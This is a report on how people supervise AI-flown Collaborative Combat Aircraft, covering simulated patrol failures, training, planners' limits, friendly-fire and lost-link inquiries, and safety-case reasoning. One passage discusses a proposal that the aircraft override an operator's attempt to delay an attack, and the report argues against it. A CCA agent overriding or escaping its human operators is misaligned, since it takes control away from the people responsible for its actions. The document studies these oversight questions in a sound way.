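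Search gives no formula or figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. A CCA is patrolling a rectangle when one corner closes because friendly artillery is about to fire through it. In 10,000 simulated patrols of a plain rectangle, the agent started to leave the area in 10. With a corner missing, it did so in 80. A ground operator with little else to do looks at the jet every 20 seconds and catches nine in ten of these departures. The fighter pilot, who can look only once every five minutes, catches one in ten. At 420 knots, the jet flies 2.3 nautical miles between the operator's looks and 35 between the pilot's.

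| Supervisor | Patrol area | Agent starts to leave | Supervisor misses it | Jet leaves the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground operator | Rectangle without the corner | 0.8% | 10% | About 1 patrol in 1,250 |
| Fighter pilot | Rectangle without the corner | 0.8% | 90% | About 1 patrol in 140 |
| Fighter pilot | Smaller, plain rectangle | 0.1% | 90% | About 1 patrol in 1,100 |

If commanders accept one departure in 1,000 patrols, the ground operator may remove the corner. The fighter pilot should give the agent a smaller rectangle that avoids the corner. The jet then covers less ground, but it does a task it is good at. A pilot who relies on experience with human wingmen might never think of this, because a human wingman would not need the help.

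The example also shows that someone has to define failure before anyone can count failures. A simulator that checks only the boundary would record a short cut near the missing corner as a success, even if it alarmed every other pilot nearby.

### Whether simulator probabilities hold in combat

Running the simulator 10,000 times gives a precise estimate of how often the agent starts to leave the area in simulation, but the rate in combat may be different. Suppose that in combat, jamming corrupts the jet's position data on one patrol in five, and that the agent then starts to leave the area 10% of the time. The overall rate would be 2.6% instead of 0.8%, and more runs would reveal this only if the simulator included that kind of jamming. Search warns that sensor data may be worse in live missions than in training, and that an agent with "ten thousand years of perfect training data" would still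 make errors if the latest update contained a bug.

The Experimental Operations Unit plans to run realistic simulations and then verify their results with live flights, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit activated*. As with the X-62A, a short run of flights without failures could not confirm a low failure rate. The unit would learn more by comparing where the jet turned on each flight with where the simulator predicted it would turn, because even flights without failures would then provide evidence of the simulator's accuracy.

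Even with accurate probabilities, a pilot could not tell whether the turn now on the display is clever or faulty, but they could better judge whether to wait and find out. Suppose a quarter of an agent's surprising turns are faults. If allowing a faulty turn does 20 times as much harm as stopping a good one, the pilot should stop any surprising turn with more than about a 5% chance of being a fault, and so should stop them all. Over empty sea, where the two mistakes might do about equal harm, the pilot should let a surprising turn continue unless it is more likely than not to be a fault.

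Tolerance of surprise could weaken operators' habit of stopping unexpected manoeuvres, which keeps people alive. An operator who has seen 30 unusual turns end well will be slower to stop the next one. The only surprise Search describes from a live flight needed stopping, and the patrol that cuts a corner is hypothetical. So there is little evidence that operators stop too many good manoeuvres, although they may have stopped some without learning that they were good.

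The manual could protect operators' habit of stopping the agent by listing situations in which they do so without first judging its behaviour, such as when it gets too close to another aircraft. They would judge surprising behaviour on its merits only when they have enough time and space to recover from a mistake.

### Where operators are learning now

At the Air & Space Forces Association panel, Lieutenant Colonel Jensen, who came from remotely piloted aircraft, recalled starting the Experimental Operations Unit with one other person, an F-35 pilot. Both had been weapons school instructors and had worked in operational testing. Their mix of backgrounds is useful because fighter pilots know what a wingman has to do and drone pilots know what it is like to depend on a data link. The unit is now about the size of a squadron and is based at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. It is writing what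 Air & Space Forces Magazine calls a "playbook" of tactics and procedures.

U.S. Air Force programme chiefs value speed. Colonel Helfrich said in the service's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that "an 85% solution in the hands of a warfighter today" is far better than a perfect one that never arrives. That may be right if the missing 15% is range or sensor quality, but if it is the guidance on when to stop the agent, operators will have to work that out for themselves.

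In early December 2026, the unit was about to begin its biggest test so far, the Emerald Flag exercise. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown from Nevada to Florida to take part (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, had said in September that the CCAs would join older and newer fighters in a combined attack on enemy air power. He expected such events to produce "intangibles like trust in the CCA", which he considered as valuable as finding out whether the radio works. To learn whether that trust is justified, the unit would also need to record which of the agent's unexpected actions pilots stopped and which of those turned out to be faults.

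It is less clear where ordinary fighter pilots will learn to direct CCAs. In May 2025 the Air Force announced a unit at Beale Air Force Base in California to keep the aircraft ready for combat. The Air Force does not plan to teach pilots there, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won’t Be ‘Schoolhouse’ to Teach Pilots*. The unit will have about a tenth of the staff of an ordinary drone squadron. IDGA's *How CCA Will Transform Military Flight Training* raises the possibility of spreading the training through a pilot's career, including the courses for flight leads and mission commanders.

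Much of the teaching will probably happen in simulators, where pilots can make mistakes that would be fatal in flight and try again. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary who made the CCA a priority, said that simulations and exercises would be key to building operators' trust (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Air Force officials told congressional researchers in 2024 that virtual training would let the aircraft fly less, which could reduce maintenance costs.

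Major James Hurley, an F-15 instructor pilot who spent a year at DARPA, thinks this saving could be a mistake. Hurley (2026), in *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies*, calls simulators "necessary but insufficient" because they cannot fully reproduce the weather, friction and behaviour of live flight, and wants CCAs to fly routinely with human crews. Kendall and Hurley could both be right if pilots practised rare emergencies in the simulator and used live flights to learn what the simulator misses. Hurley cites no comparison of simulator-trained and live-trained pilots, so the paper does not establish how much live flying is enough.

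Officers like Search and Hurley are well placed to notice a missing page in a manual or a tablet that makes a pilot look away from the fight, but they are less able to judge how common a problem is, because people remember striking cases and each officer has seen only part of the programme. People who work for the programme also have reasons to describe it favourably, and serving officers normally need clearance to publish. Search's criticism is somewhat more credible because it comes from a supporter of the aircraft, but it is mainly useful for helping researchers decide what to measure.

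In 2022, Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot, urged the Air Force to involve operators early and keep their workload manageable (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). The Air Force has since acted on the first recommendation by creating the Experimental Operations Unit. General Cropsey's warning about overloaded pilots in 2026 suggests that keeping the workload manageable is harder.

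### What planners should decide before take-off

Hurley's paper is mainly about planners, who turn a commander's aims into orders. A human pilot infers what an order leaves unsaid and adapts it when circumstances change. An agent may miss this unstated meaning, so Hurley wants planners to decide, as a routine part of preparing the air tasking order, which decisions they will keep for themselves.

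Planners would keep the decisions whose effects go beyond one fight. For example, they might forbid a CCA from changing the time of its attack, because other formations depend on it, or from switching on its radar, because that could reveal where the whole force is. They would also set how much risk the mission may take. Decisions that affect only the local fight would stay with the operator. A CCA could contribute sensor data to help identify an aircraft, but only people would declare it hostile and give clearance to fire. If the CCA lost track of a target during an attack, the operator might have to confirm that it had found the same target again. Pilots do not do this for a human wingman, so they would need to practise it.

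Hurley wants the aircraft to be able to override an operator who tries to change an attack's timing when planners have withheld that power. This could reduce human control. Suppose a pilot sees a friendly flight leaving the target area late and tries to delay the CCA's attack. The software would block the delay to keep to a schedule written the day before. A safer rule would let planners' limits stop an operator from starting an attack, but never from calling one off.

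Hurley also proposes a reporting format that would help with Search's surprises. After a mission, pilots review a mistake by asking first whether they saw the situation correctly, then whether their reasoning was sound, and then whether they carried out the decision well. Hurley wants an agent to report in the same order and estimate how confident it is in its sensor data. A pilot puzzled by a turn could then see that the agent had detected a missile launch, or that it had mistaken a cloud for one. The pilot would need to read this in seconds. Hurley objects to the separate tablets now used to control CCAs because they draw attention away from the fighter's own displays, and would build the controls into those displays instead.

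Search and Hurley disagree about how much freedom an agent should have. Search argues that the Air Force is paying for improvisation, and that if it won't allow any, it should buy remotely controlled drones or missiles. Hurley wants tightly limited tasks and dislikes the word "teaming" because it suggests that the machine shares responsibility. They are closer on weapons, since Search also leaves target selection and firing to people. Their disagreement matters more for manoeuvres, and the right amount of freedom could differ from one task to the next. Planners could use Search's grades to decide which tasks should allow improvisation.

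In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026) reaches conclusions like Hurley's about human authority. In one scenario, an F-35A leads MQ-28A Ghost Bats against enemy air defences. When a new threat appears, the Ghost Bats recommend a different formation. The mission commander checks the recommendation against the aims of the mission, sets limits and lets the Ghost Bats handle the small manoeuvres. In another, two F-35As lose contact with headquarters, and their pilots decide for themselves to continue a strike.

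In both scenarios, and in a third about watching ships, the machines function properly, the people make good decisions, and things end well. The scenarios therefore show how the work should be divided, but not whether that division would still work if there were a fault. Visser drew them from doctrine and published research, not from exercises.

The training advice is more useful. Visser wants the Royal Australian Air Force to practise with poor communications and to practise handing decisions to others when the right answer is unclear. Visser also wants it to set operators against AI planners and study where their decisions differ. Such an exercise could produce a collection of surprising machine decisions that people have had time to judge, which Search lacks. Visser warns that if the air force does not practise with AI, its people will bring habits from the commercial AI they already use.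 A pilot used to accepting a chatbot's first answer would supervise a CCA poorly.

### The people between developers and pilots

All of this advice assumes that somebody will carry information between the engineers who change an agent and the pilots who use it. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls these people integrators. They fit an AI system into an existing organisation, tell developers what users need, and teach users what the system's output means. Hardly anyone notices them when they do the job well, and people tend to blame failures on bad design or user error.

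Müller and colleagues argue that a sound tool can still fail if nobody teaches its users how to work with it. They cite Japan's naval codes in 1942. The Japanese kept using the same codeword for Midway, which let American codebreakers confirm where the next attack would fall. In a more recent example, from 2003, American military users of a planning tool kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the tool's richer options. Pilots in a fight would probably also want something simpler than a display full of confidence estimates, and an integrator could tell the engineers this before they build the display.

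The article is about AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war, so it applies to aircraft only by analogy. A squadron has an easier task in one respect, because it can fly the same patrol many times and see what the agent does. Leaders seldom decide whether to start a war, and nobody can replay the decision to see whether the advice was good.

The problem of rank applies more directly to CCA squadrons. Integrators may keep quiet about a risk because they are often temporary contractors, and the people who use the system may be powerful enough to overrule or dismiss them. In such a squadron, the integrator, perhaps a captain or a company engineer, might find that last night's update changes how the agent turns near a boundary, on a morning when the wing commander wants 20 sorties by noon.

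Müller and colleagues recommend compulsory training for integrators, minimum standards for their work, regular discussions with users, and a status that matches their importance to safety. In a squadron, that status would have to include the authority to keep the old version of the agent in use until the pilots had practised with the new one. The integrator would also need a commander outside the squadron to appeal to if overruled.

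## Accidents and friendly fire: what inquiries found

Searches in early December 2026 found no public inquiry into a combat loss caused by an AI-flown aircraft. None of the American designs has entered service, so the lack of inquiries is not evidence that they are safe. The joint review of the April 2026 YFQ-42A crash comes closest, but it dealt with a test flight and an autopilot fault.

Air defence systems and remotely piloted aircraft have longer accident records than CCAs. Since the 1980s, air defence crews have supervised systems that can find, classify and fire at aircraft with little help. Crew members must decide quickly whether the computer is right, much as a pilot must when approving a CCA's target. The record for remotely piloted aircraft also covers what happens when the data link drops. Neither kind of system generates its own tactics, so their accidents are a better guide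 to people and procedures than to AI software.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system with a radar, missile launchers and a control van. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when a person approves (control by consent), and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it (control by exception). During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

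The first was a British Tornado, the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, just after it began its descent. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the coded radio query, received no reply and fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

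The British board of inquiry found a weakness in nearly every safeguard. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world and was so broad that it also matched a descending Tornado. The Tornado's reply equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. There was a procedure for aircraft that could not reply, but the crew had to know about the fault to use it. The crew followed the published route home, which planners had drawn up without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

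The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of friendly traffic. The board thought the same shortage might explain why they had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. If so, this was what engineers call a common-cause failure, because one late shipment weakened both the crew's view of the traffic and their ability to identify it. The simpler query might not have saved the Tornado, since a power failure could have prevented that reply too, but the board concluded that its absence made the accident more likely.

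The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. Neither explains when that time began. The board's estimate is probably better, because the board had witness statements and Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. In a minute, the crew might have called the neighbouring battery. The board found that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

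The system's mode is also uncertain. The British account describes the crew launching the missile, which suggests that a person approved the shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) implies that the system was in automatic mode. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode. If a person did so here, the approval added little protection, because the crew had hardly any information that the computer lacked.

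The two governments drew different lessons. US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the missile crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, most of them in how the US Army had programmed, trained and deployed the battery. Britain could fix only some of these itself. The commander who reviewed the findings asked for a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure, and for controllers to check each aircraft's transponder reply after take-off. For the rest, the board could only send its findings to the Americans and ask British liaison officers to follow up. An ally whose jets fly in the same airspace as American CCAs would also have to rely on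 the United States to fix problems on the American side.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. According to Hawley, they told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier. Public accounts agree that Patriot operators who thought they were tracking an Iraqi ballistic missile killed one of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White, but they disagree on how it happened.

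The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which labelled the jet a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was being targeted. Each report made the others more believable, and the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre then ordered two launches.

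In Hawley's version, nobody meant to fire. Electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track on the radar. The officer in charge at the battalion said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

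Central Command's account is the official finding, but its summary doesn't explain why the operators were fooled. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, led the Army's later study of how crews supervise Patriot and knew people on the inquiry. But he published this account 14 years afterwards, and he wrote in his 2007 review that the system misclassified the jet itself. The two accounts also differ on blame. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight, a judgement he considered hindsight. Central Command announced that no discipline was warranted.

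In both versions, a safeguard contributed to the accident. If Central Command is right, operators treated a second battery as an independent check when it could make the same error as the first. Two CCAs running the same agent could mislead a pilot in the same way. If Hawley is right, the extra step added after the Tornado accident created a command whose effect depended on a setting the officer had forgotten or never knew about. An STPA is meant to identify this kind of problem, but commanders introduced the step during a war, within eleven days of the first accident.

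The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, then went to the other extreme and withdrew the units' authority to fire even in self-defence. They now needed specific permission for each shot, and a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that. In Hawley's view, this removed Patriot from combat. Patriot fired no more missiles in that phase of the war. By luck, it also faced no more ballistic missiles, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction could have done.

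### Two wrong shots in eleven

American Patriot units engaged 11 targets in the war, and two, or 18%, were friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000. Only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile.

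This ratio makes even accurate software dangerous. Suppose that a computer recognises every real missile and mislabels only one friendly sortie in 10,000, making it 99.99% accurate on friendly aircraft. Over 41,000 sorties, it would raise about four false alarms and nine true ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would be false, so a pilot would still have reason to doubt each one. A CCA patrolling over its own side's territory would also meet far more friendly aircraft than enemy ones.

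The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine interceptions confirmed and the ninth probable. It blamed the shootdowns on three shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems were supposed to share data but often did not, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation also suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, better identification and more control for operators.

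More control helps only if operators can use it. Hawley's 2007 review reports that the Army's own inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The crews had done what the Army taught them. Hawley traces the problem to earlier decisions. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. After Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust automatic mode and reduced the training and experience of its crews. Tests had shown that the software could confuse one kind of target with another, but the people learning to operate it were never told.

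Major General Michael Vane, whose command trained Patriot crews, described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do such a job reliably, and says that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. His assessment is harsher than the Defense Science Board's. If he is right, an approval step adds very little human control unless the air force also adds training.

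The U.S. Army (2004) announced changes to hardware, software and tactics. It later added checks to the chain of command and taught crews how to question the computer's labels. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course meant to familiarise less experienced crews with complex decisions. The Army also tried moving the decision to fire from two people in a van to a larger team at battalion headquarters.

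When the Army tested that arrangement with new software in 2006, simulated friendly-fire shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new version required more of operators than the training standard prepared them for. Those who requested the software's release mostly ignored this finding. Hawley was arguing for the importance of his own field, but the evaluators' conclusion supports him. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script, and that crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

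### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's ship-defence system, Aegis, has much the same manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes as Patriot. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how much depends on the organisation that uses the system.

| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Navy doctrine favoured decisions by people |
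| People identifying a contact | Two in a van, often with little experience | Several qualified sailors, who can do it by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Attitude taught in training | Trust the system and react quickly | Expect parts of the system to fail |

The contrast is less clear in an emergency. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that identification equipment may be faulty and tells crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. If time is short, however, it tells them to assume the contact is an enemy. Under that rule, the Tornado, which did not reply, would also have been treated as an enemy.

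The comparison also does not control for differences in circumstances. A ship at sea and a battery beside an air base deal with different traffic, and a ballistic missile allows less time than an aircraft. Manuals show what a service wanted its crews to do, which may differ from what they did. The safest conclusion is that the same degree of automation can come with very different amounts of human checking, so a CCA's technical mode is a poor guide to how well a squadron controls it.

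People can also misread a system that works. In 1988, the crew of the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, reported a climbing Iranian airliner as descending. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) adds details that help explain the mistake. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, and the captain did not know this. Anyone who looked up the old number would have found a descending aircraft. Only four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, and the officer who could have checked its altitude on the display did not.

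A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data but no Aegis. Its captain held fire because the airliner was not behaving like a combat aircraft. A correct judgement was therefore possible, but the crew that fired did not reach it. The Navy later spent seven years studying decisions under stress and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays.

In December 2024, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg made a mistake closer to Patriot's. They took two F/A-18s from their own carrier group for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis in Yemen, shot one down over the Red Sea and narrowly missed the other. Both crew members of the lost jet survived. The group had been in the Red Sea for only seven days and had made its first strikes hours earlier, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

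The investigation was published in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, and a friendly-fire warning that came too late. The U.S. Navy summarised the causes as too little training with the rest of the group, poor cohesion across it, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning colleagues who speak up firmly when they think a decision is wrong. A service that prefers human judgement still needs people who have practised together and will contradict a superior. An F-22 pilot with a tablet is alone in the cockpit, so any challenge would have to come by radio.

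Later wars have produced more cases but few findings. Central Command said an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) counts four American fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in that conflict. One pilot ejected after Kuwaiti forces hit the jet by mistake, and had to be rescued from Iran about a month later after a missile hit another jet the pilot was flying (CBS News, *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*, 2026). Searches found no published inquiry into these losses. The F-16 case could be the most useful for the CCA, because the mistaken targeting came from another aircraft rather than a ship or ground battery.

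### When the link fails

A weapon's operator can lose contact with commanders, just as a drone can lose contact with its operator. In January 2020, an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. According to the Iranian commander, whose account Bode and Watts relate, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not get through to ask for permission to fire, and had about ten seconds to decide before he fired. The commander had an interest in blaming one operator and a bad connection, so the details are uncertain. But the case shows why planners need to decide beforehand whether operators who can't reach their commanders should hold fire or use their own judgement.

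Mishap records for remotely piloted aircraft show several ways a lost-link plan can fail. In April 2006 a Predator B of the US border agency crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot's console had frozen and that he had moved control to a second console without using the checklist. A lever on the second console was set to cut off the fuel. The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why, so he shut down the ground transmitter to trigger the lost-link plan. The plan told the aircraft to climb, which it could not do without engine power.

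In August 2010 a Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its control link in Maryland and flew 23 miles, into the restricted airspace around Washington, before operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault that stopped the drone from following its instructions to return. In September 2009 the crew of an armed Reaper lost control of it over Afghanistan. The aircraft stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, and an American fighter shot it down. Official accounts establish the main facts of both cases, although the Air Force released little about why the Reaper did not turn back.

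Drones lose their communication links often enough to matter. In 2014 the Washington Post reviewed military records and counted more than 400 major accidents involving large American drones since 2001. Links had failed or dropped out in more than a quarter of the worst crashes. The lost link may not have caused every one of these crashes, since a failing aircraft may also lose its radio. Accident records also cannot show how often lost-link plans work, because a drone that loses contact and flies home produces no accident report.

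The case closest to a CCA involves Russia's S-70 Okhotnik, a large, jet-powered combat drone designed to work with a crewed fighter. On 5 October 2024, one fell in Ukrainian-held territory near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. Photographs of the wreck confirm the type and location. Video appears to show another aircraft shooting it down, and most analysts think this was the Russian fighter flying with it, possibly an Su-57. The usual explanation is that the Russians had lost control of the drone and wanted to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because Russia has published no inquiry. Nobody outside Russia knows whether the link, the autopilot or something else failed, or how autonomously the drone was operating.

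If that explanation is right, a crewed fighter was the last fallback, as it was for the Reaper. Shooting down the S-70 stopped it from flying further, but the enemy still got the wreckage. This fallback also works only if a fighter with a missile to spare is close enough. If one jammer cut the links to several CCAs, a single F-22 could hardly chase them all.

### The accidents that did not happen

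Inquiries begin with a loss, so they rarely record the times when a control worked. Business Insider reported from the investigation that the Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. That near miss became public only because the same crew had shot down another jet. Hawley cites anecdotal reports from the 1991 Gulf War of Patriot crews nearly hitting friendly aircraft while operating in automatic mode. With a proper count of those incidents, the Army might have learned of the risk 12 years before the Tornado shootdown.

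Without such counts, very different problems can look the same. For example, two squadrons might each shoot down two friendly aircraft in a year. In the first, the agents proposed 100 friendly aircraft as targets and the pilots refused 98. In the second, the agents proposed only two and the pilots approved both. The inquiries into the four shootdowns might read alike, but the first squadron needs a better agent and the second needs better checking. The central store of near-miss reports proposed in the Senate's draft defence bill would help distinguish these cases if pilots also reported the bad targets they refused.

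The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot and the Army inquiries that Hawley quotes are classified, so outsiders depend on summaries and on what insiders choose to publish. The 2006 Patriot tests showed that changes made after an accident do not necessarily fix the problem.

| Incident | Layer that failed | Layer that held or was missing | Change made afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Monitoring: the crew misread the airliner's altitude | The captain of the USS Sides held fire, but nobody stopped the Vincennes | Research on stress and new Aegis displays |
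| Predator B, Nogales, 2006 | Training and procedure: the pilot skipped a checklist | The lost-link plan needed a working engine | The safety board issued 22 recommendations |
| Tornado, 2003 | Identification, training and rules of engagement | No full link to headquarters | Launchers on standby; British changes to transponder checks and warnings |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Command: operators reinforced one another's error, or an order had an unintended effect | No independent check on the missile track | Air Force approval for every shot; later, revised training and software |
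| Reaper, Afghanistan, 2009 | Link and, apparently, the plan for losing it | A crewed fighter shot it down | Not public |
| Fire Scout, Maryland, 2010 | Fallback: software did not follow the return plan | Operators regained the link | The Navy suspended flights to fix the software |
| S-70, Ukraine, 2024 | Control of the drone, reportedly | A crewed fighter probably shot it down, but Ukraine recovered the wreck | None announced |
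| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Training, equipment and teamwork | The crew did not fire at a third friendly aircraft | The Navy reported "accountability actions" |

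## Safety cases: judging the layers together

Before an air force flies or fields an aircraft, somebody has to decide whether its safeguards, taken together, are good enough. British officials combine the evidence in a safety case, while American officials decide through several separate approvals.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The Military Aviation Authority's *Air System Safety Cases* is the British regulation on safety cases for all military aircraft except lower-risk drones. Under it, a safety case consists of a claim that the aircraft is safe in a defined setting, evidence such as test results, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. The regulator gives the argument priority because evidence without one is "unexplained and therefore meaningless", and says that people often neglect the argument.

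A safety case might claim that an uncrewed wingman will not fire at friendly aircraft. Nobody can prove that this will never happen, so the claim needs to specify the operating conditions and a maximum rate. A hypothetical version might say that when one F-22 pilot directs two CCAs against distant targets and friendly aircraft are reporting their positions, a CCA will fire at a friendly aircraft in no more than one in 100,000 engagements. The safety case then divides this claim into smaller ones that can be tested.

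| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely proposes a friendly aircraft as a target | Simulations, and flights with real sensors | The enemy may use a deception that testers did not try |
| The pilot refuses nearly all the friendly aircraft that the agent proposes (weakest link) | Exercises with false targets among the proposals | The pilot has seconds to decide and sees much the same data as the agent |
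| The missile cannot leave without a current approval for that target | Code checks, and tests with expired and withdrawn approvals | A later update may alter the lock |
| The jet breaks off if it loses its link and the approval expires | Trials with the link switched off | Partial jamming may leave the link apparently working |

The pilot's check is the weakest safeguard because the others cannot make up for its errors. A mistaken approval opens the weapon lock just as a correct one does, however good the lock is. If the agent proposed a friendly aircraft as a target in one engagement in 1,000 and the pilot approved a quarter of these, the CCA would fire at a friendly aircraft about once in 4,000 engagements, which is 25 times the limit in the claim. A quarter is how often the trained French aircrew misjudged a simpler question.

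Whoever writes a safety case can also look for reasons to doubt it, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call "defeaters". They built this search into a set of safety-case templates for autonomous systems, funded by the British defence laboratory Dstl. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as pilots approving half the false targets in an exercise. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as pilots being unusually alert because the exercise had so many false targets.

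The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, monitors, sensors that use machine learning, and changes over time. Bloomfield and colleagues intend them to support people's own reasoning, not to be filled in like forms. They suggest trying to refute the claim in a counter-case, and acknowledge that researchers have no settled way to quantify the remaining doubts.

The loss of an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft in 2006 shows why the search for doubts matters. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod with an independent adviser, but they missed the danger. The official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated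 the safety case as paperwork. A long run of uneventful CCA flights could encourage the same assumption.

### One cause, three failures

Safety cases often rely on having several layers, which help much less if they fail together. Suppose that three layers each fail once in 100 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the layer has to work. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail at once is

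0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three. That cause occurs once in 1,000 demands, and each layer's separate failures occur nine times in 1,000. The chance that all three fail becomes

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000. In a war with 2,000 such demands, commanders who assumed independence would expect no failures, but they should expect two.

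Nearly all of the second figure comes from the shared cause, so adding a fourth layer with the same weakness, or even preventing every separate failure, would leave it at about one in 1,000. Protecting one of the three layers from the shared cause would help far more. If that layer still failed once in 100 demands, but for unrelated reasons, the combined figure would improve to about one in 90,000.

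Bad conditions can make layers fail together even when no single event defeats them all. Suppose each layer fails once in 1,000 demands on nine missions in ten, but 91 times in 1,000 on the tenth, when jamming is heavy. Each layer's failure rate still averages one in 100, but all three would fail together about once in 13,000 demands, almost always on the jammed missions. Testers who fly mainly in good conditions could measure each layer accurately and still miss how often the layers fail together.

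For the friendly-fire claim, several shared causes are realistic.

| Shared cause | What it can defeat together | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Friendly position reports, replies to the coded radio query, and the pilot's order to stop | Safe corridors where no CCA may fire, stored in the jet before take-off |
| One wrong identification feed | The agent's target list, the pilot's display and the controller's advice | A source that does not use the feed, such as a camera or a voice call to the friendly flight |
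| Time pressure | The pilot's check, the controller's answer and a commander's second opinion | Decisions before the flight about what to do when nobody has time to check |
| A common software update | The agents in every CCA, and the monitor if it comes in the same update | Separate updates for the monitor, and a delay before all the jets get the new agent |

These remedies also have drawbacks, which a safety case should list. An enemy who learns where the safe corridors are could fly through them, and jets with different versions of the agent would be harder for one pilot to predict.

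### Putting a number on a pilot

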